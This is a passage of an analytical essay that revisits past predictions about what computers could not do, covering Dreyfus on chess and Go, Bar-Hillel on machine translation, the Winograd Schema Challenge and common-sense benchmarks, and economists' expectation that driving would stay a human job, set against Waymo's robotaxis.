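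In 1965 and 1966 Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, wrote a much better chess program, Mac Hack. It played in four tournaments in 1967, winning three games, drawing three and losing twelve. After the Massachusetts amateur championship it was rated 1239, about the level of a weak club player. Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play it that year, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for researchers in the field printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as the only comment.

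Dreyfus protested that he was stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. That is a fair description of the sentence, but he also wrote that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He reasoned that a chess program must skip most possible moves, so it will sometimes skip the winning one. He added that this was only a practical objection, because a machine could in principle calculate everything.

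The practical objection failed anyway. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. In 2006 a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat the world champion at the time, Vladimir Kramnik, and a phone can now beat anyone. Deep Blue had nothing like a chess master's sense of where to look, but it could count out about 200 million positions a second, which was enough to win.

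Dreyfus also predicted that a chess player who zeroed in and had a machine do the counting out would be "a formidable opponent". This forecast held up in the years after Deep Blue, when strong players with computers could beat computers playing alone. Now the human partner adds little or nothing.

Dreyfus was not the only thoughtful person to be wrong about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that *only* played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Although he offered this as speculation, it states the need premise about as plainly as anyone has, and Deep Blue refuted it eighteen years later. Chess is the clearest case of that premise failing, because the winning machine had no generality at all.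 Chatbots can now discuss poetry, but a grandmaster who wants a strong opponent still uses a dedicated chess program.

In his table, Dreyfus put Go in the same box as chess and gave the human method for both as "global intuition and detailed counting out". Counting out alone never produced a strong Go player. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, combined search with neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units whose connections change with training. The networks picked out promising moves and evaluated whole positions without looking ahead, and the search worked out the details. This is close to what Dreyfus had said a good player does, so he was right about the method, but AlphaGo used it on digital computers.

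### What else Papert objected to

Papert used the Mac Hack game to pose a dilemma for Dreyfus, who had said that existing computers were near their limit and that significant developments in areas such as chess would have to wait for an entirely new kind of computer. If Mac Hack counts as a significant development, Dreyfus's way of finding that limit had already misled him. If it doesn't count, on the grounds that it was no world champion, the limit may be above most human performance, in which case researchers who hope to match ordinary people are not deluding themselves.

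Papert also accused Dreyfus of treating his own failure to think of a method as a reason to believe there was none. This is the most useful criticism in the paper, because it applies to so many later arguments. Dreyfus could not see how a computer would use a vague sense of the whole to interpret the parts, and concluded that it couldn't. Some of the programs Papert described already did this in simple ways. One took a line drawing of stacked blocks, in which no single corner shows which surface belongs to which block, and combined evidence from the corners to separate the blocks.

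Papert complained too that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers and inferred the limits of all digital machines from the "puny machines" of the 1950s. Draughts is a good test of this complaint. Dreyfus put draughts in the simple area and chess in the complex one, partly because a draughts program can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert took seven as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a draughts position. On that figure the number of sequences twenty moves long is

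7²⁰ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁶

A machine that examined a million of the possibilities in draughts every second would need about 2,500 years to get through them all, so draughts programs also had to leave some out. Chess is much harder, with about thirty legal moves per position, but the difference is one of degree, and faster computers and better programs can overcome it.

Papert's reply is sometimes unfair. He wrote that hardly a paragraph of Dreyfus was free of technical nonsense, and he denied that the field had stagnated. He described two kinds of extremist, the followers of Dreyfus and the "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected machines that organized themselves. Papert thought intelligence came from a great deal of knowledge and well-defined operations on it, so he saw the main obstacles as shortages of money and talented people. He was right that an intelligent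 system would have to be very large. But the systems that eventually filled in the "none" column start with random connections and adjust them during training, which is much closer to what the romantics had in mind.

### The verdict of 2014

Half a century later, Dreyfus's reputation had recovered. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known predictions and called his "astoundingly prescient". They credited him with seeing that the optimism of 1965 would fade, that ambiguity would be a serious obstacle and that people recognize objects by largely unconscious processes. They thought he was often right for the right reasons, and were more impressed because he had no background in the subject.

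In their view, Dreyfus was overconfident and pushed good observations to extremes, such as the claim that the boundary was near. As evidence, they mentioned that digital machines could by then beat everyone at chess, translate most passages into something understandable and win at *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show full of wordplay.

Calling Dreyfus overconfident was reasonable in 2014. Machines could play chess, translate roughly and win a quiz show, but these looked like exceptions to a list that otherwise held. No machine could yet beat the best Go players or discuss a riddle. Machines can now do nearly everything on the list, including handle ambiguous language, which was the example Armstrong and colleagues gave of Dreyfus being right for the right reasons. "Overconfident" suggests a sound prediction stated too strongly, but Dreyfus's main conclusion, that digital computers could not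 do these things, was false.

The same paper's comparison of Dreyfus with the organizers of a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College has aged even more. The organizers hoped to make significant progress in a couple of months towards machines that use language, form concepts, solve problems reserved for humans and improve themselves. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues could write that none of this had been achieved, and that Dreyfus, an outsider, had done far better than the experts. Machines now use language and solve problems that defeated experts, and they do a growing share of the research that improves them. The organizers were right that digital computers could do it, though they underestimated the time it would take by decades.

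Armstrong and colleagues also drew a lesson that has held up better. They thought the researchers of 1965 should have given Dreyfus's analysis some probability of being right and watched whether the cycle of success, excitement and stalling continued. It did, for decades, and anyone who had relied on his analysis to forecast the *next* twenty years would have been more accurate than Simon.

### Do neural networks vindicate him?

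Dreyfus's defenders can say, with some justification, that he was attacking programs made of explicit rules, and that the breakthroughs came only after researchers stopped writing rules and trained neural networks instead. In 1965 he quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who hoped for a computer "whose natural operation is in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which fairly describes a neural network. He also quoted two researchers who complained that no program could invent its own features for recognizing patterns, which neural networks learn to do.

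The design of language models fits his account of people surprisingly well. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, notes that a mechanism called attention lets a model "zero in" on what is relevant without rules that say what relevance is. For each word *i*, the model calculates a score *s* for every word *j* that it can draw on, and turns the scores into weights:

weightᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

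The weights add up to 1. If there are only two words and their scores are 3 and 0, they get about 95 per cent and 5 per cent of the weight. No word gets exactly zero, so every word the model attends to has at least a slight influence, like the things on the fringe of a chess player's awareness. The model gets out of the circle that worried Dreyfus by repeating this process through many layers. In each layer, the provisional meaning of one word can adjust the meanings of others.

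But Dreyfus's claim covered digital computers in general, not only rule-based programs. He wrote that machines that might one day manage the non-formal area "could not be digital computers", and in the long run he looked to "non-digital automata". Shannon also called for a different type of computer from any that existed. Neural networks run on digital chips that do ordinary arithmetic, though far more of it than was practical in 1965.

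Dreyfus had considered something like this escape. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain, but he dismissed this as impractical because nobody knew the brain's equations and calculating even the simplest reaction would take far too long. He did not foresee that a very crude imitation of nerve cells, without any chemistry, would be enough.

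Dreyfus confused how a machine is built with how it solves a problem, though he came close to seeing the difference himself. He pointed out that a chemical solution settles into equilibrium without going through a series of steps, even though a computer could calculate the result in steps. Conversely, a chip that works in discrete steps can run a process that weighs thousands of vague similarities at once.

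Dreyfus's later opinions are the best evidence against the defence, because he lived to see neural networks and was still pessimistic. According to Brey, he agreed by 1988 that they were compatible with his view of intelligence, but he doubted that they would generalize sensibly to new situations. Somebody who has only eaten apples indoors knows that they are also edible outdoors, but a network would have to determine which of its past experiences were relevant, and any of them might be. Brey explains that this seemed to require millions of processing units instead of dozens or hundreds, a humanlike body, and something like a childhood in which to learn.

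Neural networks needed the millions of units, which they now have, but not the body or the childhood, at least for work done in words. Language models learned what they know about apples mostly from text. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) counts Dreyfus as a critic of both rule-based programs and neural networks, because he thought both ignored people's involvement in the world. He expected neural networks to fall short, so it would be odd to credit him with their success.

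Shakeri defends a different part of Dreyfus's view. He grants that Dreyfus was partly wrong about the engineering, but argues that a machine still has nothing at stake. He says it can assign a probability of 60 per cent to one reading of a situation and 40 per cent to another, but cannot recognize that some situations call for commitment instead of a probability. This may be true, and may matter a great deal for other reasons, but nobody can score it as a forecast about work until someone names a task that a machine will fail at because it has nothing at stake.

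## Did translation and common sense need a machine that knows the world?

Dreyfus called translation the area with the "most unequivocal failure", and he relied on the testimony of Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician who was one of the first people to study machine translation full time, at MIT in the early 1950s. By 1960 Bar-Hillel had decided that the field's main goal was out of reach, and his best-known argument used the sentence "The box was in the pen."

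### The box in the pen

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) gives the example of a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Suppose "pen" can mean only a thing for writing or an enclosure for small children. Anyone who knows English picks the enclosure without noticing there was a choice. A translator into French has to choose between the two meanings, because French has a different word for each. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer choose the right one.

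Readers get this right because they know roughly how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a fountain pen, and the story gives no sizes. Warren Weaver, the mathematician whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had hoped that a machine could work out a word's meaning from enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who already know what the text leaves out.

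Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine knowledge of the world. He answered that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, a requirement he called "utterly chimerical". Somebody who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them all. He accepted that a machine might make such inferences too, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

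Bar-Hillel also explained why the field looked closer to success than it was. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles all but four words, and each of those has three possible translations, only 3⁴ = 81 renderings are left. Eliminating the others makes the job look almost done, but the four remaining words are the ones that require knowledge to translate. He expected that no conceivable effort would complete the last few per cent of the work.

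This argument has all three premises of a generality argument: computers lacked knowledge of the world, translating as well as a qualified person required it, and computers would not get it in the "foreseeable future". That phrase gives no date, and Bar-Hillel became more pessimistic over time. In 1954, according to Time's *Translation Trouble*, he had given up on machine translation of literature but still had hopes for technical prose. In Bar-Hillel (1962), he counted himself among a growing minority who were quite certain that unaided machines "will never approach" qualified translators, even on technical material.

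### The ALPAC review

In 1964, after the US government had funded machine translation research for about a decade, the sponsors asked a committee to review the field. One member, Oettinger, had already agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique (Oettinger 1963). The committee's report, ALPAC (1966), found that no machine had translated general scientific text without human editing and that none was about to.

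The report printed four programs' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". Another turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". Russian has one word for cell and cage and another for tissue and fabric, so this is the same kind of ambiguity as in the "pen" example. In a test with physics documents, people who read raw machine output were 21 per cent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Editing the output helped, but in the committee's own trial it took as long as translating from scratch.

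Much of ALPAC's case was about demand. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month, so the committee saw no reason to spend large sums mechanizing such a small trade.

Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years and persuaded the public that the field was hopeless. The report was probably not the only cause of the cuts. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the sponsors had been growing more pessimistic and cutting funds for four or five years, and the Georgetown University project, whose output the committee criticized, had received no funding after 1963. Hutchins also thinks the famous figure of $20 million spent on the research is too high, and that $12 million to $13 million is closer.

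The report's forecast was careful. The committee admitted that machine translation might arrive suddenly but thought this very unlikely. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day but said nobody knew when. All of these judgments have held up. Hutchins points out a weakness, which is that the committee considered only the American government's need to read Russian. A company publishing a manual in nine languages or a tourist reading a menu had different needs.

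### Writing common sense down by hand

Other researchers set out to build the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed, to give machines common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that goes unstated. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed in 1959 a program that would accept facts written in formal logic and deduce what to do. In his example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. Given that his car is at home and that he can walk to it, the program deduces that he should walk to the car and then drive. Bar-Hillel, who was at the conference where McCarthy presented the proposal, called it half-baked.

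In his 1987 paper "Generality in Artificial Intelligence", McCarthy acknowledged that programs still lacked generality and that nobody knew how to make a general store of common-sense knowledge that any program could use.

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project in Texas to give a machine everyday knowledge. Its staff typed in facts as logical statements, such as that people stop buying things after they die. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. He worked on it until his death in 2023, by which time it had taken well over a thousand person-years and contained tens of millions of statements. Some companies and government agencies found uses for it, but it never became able to learn from general reading as he had hoped. Bar-Hillel was right to be pessimistic about building such an encyclopedia for as long as people had to write it themselves.

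### A test made of pronouns

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a way to measure whether a machine had common sense. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell its history, and they include two of the people who developed it with him. A Winograd schema, named after the researcher Terry Winograd, is a pair of sentences like these:

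- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second "it" is the suitcase. Only one word changes, so a crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gives the same answer both times and gets only one right. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that a machine could solve from word associations. For example, they ruled out a sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

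Knowledge seemed to be the only way left to solve the schemas. To pick the right noun in one of them, a reader apparently has to know that a thing won't fit if it is too big or the container is too small. Bar-Hillel's example of the pen relied on much the same fact. Other schemas required knowledge of gratitude, eyesight or how to behave at parties. The designers believed that a machine that could handle all this would also know a great deal more.

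Douglas Hofstadter had once guessed that unbeatable chess would take general intelligence, but in a February 2011 email he warned that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding.

For several years the test looked very hard. Six programs entered the only contest, in 2016, and the best solved 58 per cent of the sixty pronoun problems in the opening round. Most of the others relied on knowledge their makers had added for the published examples, so they did no better than chance on new ones. A later program solved 84 per cent of the schemas when people analysed the sentences and supplied the background facts by hand, but fewer than half when software did the analysis. Reasoning was apparently easier than preparing the information the program needed.

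In May 2019 a language model scored 72.5 per cent on a standard set of 273 sentences, and in November another scored 90.1 per cent. People score between 92 and 96 per cent in most studies.

A simple version of the method goes like this. A language model gives a probability to any piece of text, so a program can write the sentence out twice, with a different noun in place of the pronoun, and compare:

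P(… because *the trophy* is too large) and P(… because *the suitcase* is too large)

It answers with whichever noun makes the text more probable. The best systems of 2019 also had extra training on thousands of similar problems.

Many of those problems came from WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 that other researchers had paid online workers to write. The researchers used software to filter out problems whose wording gave away the answer. The set was meant to stay difficult until machines had real common sense. The first good system scored 79 per cent on it, against 94 per cent for people, and by 2021 the best had passed 91 per cent. Some of the problems were poor because they still contained the answer. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with "the square tablecloths", and the question is whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

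### Did the models have common sense?

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the models lacked common sense, or at least that the test gave little reason to think they had it. Word association could solve about one in seven of the schemas in the standard set, and some answers may have leaked into the models' training texts. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for their choice. The researchers draw the general lesson that a machine need not do a task by the same method people use.

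That lesson is sound, and few teams have admitted so frankly that their own test failed. But the case against the models was weaker than the paper suggests. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, scored 88 per cent on such problems without extra training on them, so training for the test cannot explain its result. The paper concedes that the main study it relies on did not cover models of that kind.

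It also suggested better tests, such as giving free-form answers to open questions about a long document, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both every day. They can also explain why the trophy is the thing that's too large. If this isn't real common sense, it is hard to know what a machine would have to do to show it.

### Was Bar-Hillel right about translation?

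Translators also have to resolve pronouns like Winograd's. Suppose a gardener prefers the shovel to the rake because "it" was badly made. German uses a different pronoun for each tool, so the translator must work out that "it" means the rake. Kocijan and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which translation systems handled such sentences badly. These were narrow systems, trained only to translate, and they lacked the kind of knowledge Bar-Hillel had said they would need.

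Hundreds of millions of people used machine translation despite its mistakes. A wrong pronoun hardly matters in a menu or a hotel review. Whether a machine needs to know about the world in order to translate therefore depends on how good the translation has to be. Bar-Hillel wanted translations as good as a qualified translator's, with nobody checking them, and he was probably right that a machine needs to know about the world to meet that standard.

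Bar-Hillel was wrong that machines could not get the necessary knowledge. A current language model that translates the story of John and his toy box normally takes "pen" to mean a playpen. Nobody had to write the encyclopedia, because the models learned the sizes of pens and boxes from the text they trained on. Weaver was half right. A model does use the words on either side of an ambiguous word, but it interprets them with what it learned from billions of other sentences. Bar-Hillel's 1960 prediction held if "the foreseeable future" meant twenty or thirty years, but his "never" of 1962 has failed for technical prose in the major languages. Machines are still weaker in languages with little written text, and publishers still want human translators for novels.

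Bar-Hillel's practical advice has aged best. He wanted machines to produce drafts and people he called "post-editors" to correct them, and much professional translation now works that way. This has not served translators well. In ALPAC's trial, people took as long to edit as to translate, but said they would accept less per word for editing. Agencies today also pay less for editing than for translating.

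In 1965 a physicist who translated Russian joked that he did not yet need to sabotage the machinery to save his job. The number of Americans working as interpreters and translators grew between 2006, when Google launched its free translation service, and the early 2020s, so improvements in narrow systems did not wipe out the occupation. But that growth is weak evidence about the period since chatbots arrived. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in early 2024, more than a third of the translators who replied said they had already lost work to generative AI.

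### What do models still get wrong?

SimpleBench is a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of which contain a trick. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7 per cent. According to SimpleBench, OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from late 2025, scored 76.4 per cent. Claude Fable 5 reached 81.9 per cent in June 2026. Tabbit, a browser company, could not recheck the figures, but its page *SimpleBench* (2026) lists a score of 86.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026.

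This is best called a tie. Each of the nine people answered 25 questions, which makes 225 answers, and the standard error of their average is at least

√(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 percentage points. The model's lead is 2.9.

Models do worse on questions designed to trick them. In the most famous one, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Jo put this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times without further instructions, and it never gave the right answer. When told to set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85 per cent of the time. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Sonnet 4.6 scored 100 out of 100 with the same instruction, but 30 per cent or less when the instruction was one part of a long prompt like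 those in commercial products.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) offers an explanation. It varied the distance and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking is a sensible answer. In all seven models tested, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both destinations. Needing the car only made the models more likely to choose driving at any given distance. They apparently weighed that need against the shortness of the walk, when it should have decided the answer. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that chose to drive in every version of the question, did this, but it gave the need for the car more weight. McCarthy's imaginary program of 1959 would not have made this mistake, because it had to be where the car was before it could drive it.

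*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 questions of this sort, each with an impossible premise hidden among many numbers. One type asks for a plan to prevent yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve models tested, but it spotted the problem and declined to go along with it only 54.8 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Both models are now out of date. The researchers also kept rewriting questions until a strong model failed, so these figures do not show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. The models often answered correctly when asked about the relevant fact directly, without the misleading task.

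This weakness differs from the one Bar-Hillel described, because these models have the facts he thought machines would lack but sometimes fail to use them. The result may be the same for someone who relies on the answer, but this weakness is much easier to fix, since a line or two of extra instructions corrected many of the errors.

Formal training may even hinder everyday reasoning. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (October 2026) found that models trained to reason at length are nearly perfect where everyday reasoning follows textbook logic, but much worse where the two differ. For example, if a father tells his daughter "I'll give you ten pounds if you mow the lawn", she understands that she won't get the money if she doesn't mow it, although this does not follow in formal logic.

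It is also unclear how well performance on any one of these tests predicts performance on the others. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 models, most of them small and a few years old, four well-known common-sense tests, including WinoGrande, and eight tasks that seem to need the same ability. The test scores helped predict which models could keep track of a character's false beliefs or identify impossible sequences of physical events, but they were little use for predicting which models could recognize sarcasm.

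## Why did economists expect driving to stay a human job?

People often can't explain how they do things, so nobody can type in all their skills the way Lenat's staff spent decades typing in what people know about the world. Economists built an influential theory of computers and jobs on this limit, and driving became their standard example of work that computers could not take over.

### Routine and non-routine tasks

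Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, divided jobs into tasks and asked which ones a computer could do. They called a task *routine* if a machine can do it by following explicit, programmed rules. Examples are calculating a payroll and moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. A task is *non-routine* if nobody understands its rules well enough to write them as a program.

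Economists drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi pointed out that studying the theory of the motor car cannot replace a driver's skill. Autor and colleagues gave steering through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque as examples of non-routine tasks. Most adults find both easy, but the economists wrote that the abilities involved "cannot at present be described in terms of a set of programmable rules".

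The cheque was a poor example even in 2003. Since the late 1990s, banks had been using neural networks to read handwritten amounts on millions of cheques a day, and people handled the ones the networks could not read. The networks learned from examples, so nobody had written rules for recognizing a badly formed 7. Autor and colleagues mentioned neural networks in a footnote, but only to say that they had played little part in the computer revolution so far.

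| Kind of task | Examples given in 2003 | Expected effect of computers | In 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine, mental | Record-keeping, calculation | Replace people | Computers do most of it |
| Routine, manual | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly | Replace people | Machines do much of it, but people still pick many goods in warehouses |
| Non-routine, mental | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing others | Make people more productive | Language models can diagnose and draft, usually with a person checking; people still manage people |
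| Non-routine, manual | Cleaning buildings, truck driving | Little effect | People do most of it, but some vehicles drive themselves |

For every row except the last, the economists summed up their theory in a formula for output, *Q*:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here *R* is routine labour, *C* is computers, *N* is non-routine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. The formula adds computers to routine labour because they can replace it, so when computers get cheaper, the wage for routine work falls too. Non-routine labour multiplies the rest, so it becomes more valuable as the amount of routine work increases. If β is a half, quadrupling the amount of routine work doubles what an extra hour of non-routine work adds to output. The formula has no term for a computer that does non-routine work.

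Bank tellers show how this can work. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, reports that the number of American tellers rose from 500,000 to about 550,000 between 1980 and 2010, even as cash machines spread. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more time selling loans and credit cards. The protection was temporary, and the number of tellers has since fallen well below 500,000 as customers have moved to banking by phone.

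The theory fit past employment trends well. Autor and colleagues ranked American jobs by the tasks they involve and followed employment from 1960 to 1998. On a scale where the 1960 average is 50, non-routine work with other people rose to 62 and routine mental work fell to 44, with the largest shifts in the industries that computerized fastest. But non-routine manual work, which includes driving, also fell, from 50 to 41, and the fall was fastest in the 1960s, before most workplaces had computers. The expectation that driving would stay a human job was therefore based on Polanyi's argument, not on these figures.

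### The left turn

In their 2004 book, Levy and Murnane argued that computers "cannot easily substitute for humans" in jobs like driving. They gave the example of a driver turning left against traffic, who faces "a wall of images and sounds" from oncoming cars, traffic lights, shopfronts, billboards, trees and a policeman, and has to judge where each thing is and whether it is a hazard. They wrote that putting the knowledge this requires into software was "at present" enormously difficult "for all but highly structured situations". A newspaper columnist's blog post, *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, quotes the passage.

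That statement was careful and accurate in 2004. But the book was also about which skills people should learn, and such advice is useful only if the limit lasts. Levy and Murnane expected the boundary between human and computer work to keep moving in the same direction, and wrote that what was true of rising skill requirements would be "even more true tomorrow".

Other people dropped the qualifications. In January 2005, the MIT News article *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write* described non-routine work as "the kind that computers cannot do".

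### From the desert to Lombard Street

In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered 7 of the 150 miles before it got stuck on an embankment, according to a Rockefeller Foundation profile of Chris Urmson, who worked on the vehicle. A Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun won the next race, in 2005.

DARPA held the 2007 race on the streets of a disused air base, and Urmson's team from Carnegie Mellon University won. The cars had to obey traffic rules and make the left turn across moving traffic that Levy and Murnane had described in their book three years earlier. The situation was still highly structured, because the organizers had left out pedestrians and traffic lights.

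Google hired both Thrun and Urmson. *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* recounts that the company's founders first asked for 100,000 miles on public roads, which took the team less than a year. The founders then chose ten 100-mile routes, including the hairpin bends of Lombard Street in San Francisco. A trip didn't count if the person behind the wheel steered or braked even once. The team completed all ten in a year and a half. American Scientist's *Leave the Driving to It* reports that Google by then had seven cars, which had driven 140,000 miles with a person on board who seldom intervened.

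San Francisco traffic is not a highly structured situation, so the technical claim was out of date by about 2010. But completing ten chosen routes is much easier than taking any passenger anywhere on any day.

### Why the taxis took another ten years

Carmakers and technology companies expected to close that gap quickly. In 2015 Urmson said his team was committed to making sure that his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence at sixteen. Ford promised a fleet of driverless taxis by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but it did not, and Urmson's team and Ford also missed their targets.

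Forecasts about jobs were just as confident, and Karen Levy collects several in *RoboTruckers*, a chapter on the future of trucking. The White House warned in 2016 that self-driving technology would threaten or substantially alter at least 80 per cent of heavy truck-driving jobs, and the International Transport Forum expected demand for drivers in America and Europe to fall by 50 to 70 per cent by 2030. The demonstrations were less impressive. In one, a self-driving truck took 50,000 cans of beer 120 miles across Colorado, but with a safety driver on board and an escort of four police cars, three company vehicles and two tow trucks.

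The main difficulty was reliability. Thrun estimated that Google's car could go about 50,000 miles on freeways without a major mistake, which sounds like a lot. But American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car is exactly that dangerous, the probability that it goes *n* miles without a death is

e^(−rn), where r = 1.2 / 100,000,000

Cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a 5 per cent chance of going 250 million miles without a death. To be reasonably sure that its cars were no deadlier than people, a company would therefore need to drive them about that far without a death, or roughly 1,800 times as far as Google's cars had gone by 2010. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the state barred the company from further tests there.

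Most driving is repetitive, and self-driving cars could handle that part early. Developers spent most of the following decade on rare situations, such as a mattress in the road or a traffic light that has lost power. The sceptics deserve some credit, because their argument was strongest for unexpected situations within a task.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By September 2026 it was carrying passengers in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo does not publish a detailed breakdown of its fleet, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) lists Bloomberg estimates that add up to at least 3,600 cars, about a third of them around San Francisco.

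The most detailed public figures come from California's regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, 50 per cent more than a year earlier. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles there from July to September. At that rate, they would cover 250 million miles in less than two years.

Waymo reported 201 collisions in those three months, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of figures the regulator has published in this form. The count includes even slight contact, so it can't be compared with police statistics on human drivers, who rarely report minor scrapes. Waymo's own studies find that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. The cars still have serious weaknesses, and Waymo kept them off freeways for more than two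 months in 2026 after several safety incidents.

Remote staff also helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, about 4 times per 100 rides, or once every 206 miles. The roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore objects that such cars do not really drive themselves. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, however, he now counts them as driverless taxis when judging his forecast that fifty big American cities would not have such taxis before 2028.

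The effect on employment depends more on how much human help the cars need than on whether they need any. If each of those stops took someone five minutes, the total would be about 13,500 hours, or three months' work for fewer than thirty full-time employees. Waymo needs more staff than that because someone has to be on duty at all hours, but four million rides would keep thousands of taxi drivers busy.

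### Two ways round Polanyi's paradox

Autor returned to the subject in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), when Google's cars were already well known. He gave Polanyi's remark the name economists now use for it and described two ways to automate a task whose rules nobody can state.

Engineers can simplify a robot's surroundings, as Simon had suggested in 1960. Robots fit windscreens in car factories, but people replace broken windscreens, because every broken windscreen is a little different. In warehouses, robots made by Kiva Systems carried whole shelves across a level floor to workers, who picked out the goods. No robot could do the picking at a reasonable cost, although Autor and colleagues had listed picking as a routine task in 2003.

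If a programmer defines a chair as a thing with legs, a seat and a back, the program will miss stools, and if the programmer drops the back, it will accept tables. The alternative is machine learning, in which the program gets thousands of labelled pictures and works out statistically what the chairs have in common. Autor thought this might have limits too, because a traffic cone looks a bit like a chair, and people rule it out by thinking about what it would be like to sit on.

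Autor treated Google's car mainly as a case of simplified surroundings, comparing it to "a train running on invisible tracks". The car checked what its sensors detected against a detailed map prepared by hand, and it called on its human operator if the two didn't match, for example when a police officer was directing traffic in place of a signal.

That was a good description in 2014, and part of it still applies. Waymo prepares detailed maps, and its taxis stay inside fixed areas. But mapping new areas is evidently much cheaper now. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that in October 2026 the company announced almost 250 square miles of new territory, to open within about a week. The cars also rely far more on learned predictions of what other road users will do. Autor also judged more generally that the obstacles to automating work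 that needs flexibility, judgment and common sense "remain immense". That judgment has aged fairly well for manual work but badly for office work.

### Did the economists misunderstand machines?

Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, argues that Autor and colleagues wrongly assumed that the only way to automate a task is to write down the rules a person follows, a more basic mistake than underestimating progress. Autor later argued that learning programs succeed because they uncover the rules that people follow without knowing it. Susskind replies that machines often find different rules. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol with the help of a move that generations of experts had considered terrible, and a program that recognizes skin cancer from 129,450 past cases need not look for what a dermatologist looks for.

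Driving supports Susskind at least partly. Waymo's cars learn from human driving, but they also measure distances with lasers, which no human driver can do. *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* describes a Google car that slowed down on a dark country road before the engineer inside noticed a deer walking along the roadside. The premise that driving needs general ability failed as well, because software that can't do anything except drive can operate a taxi.

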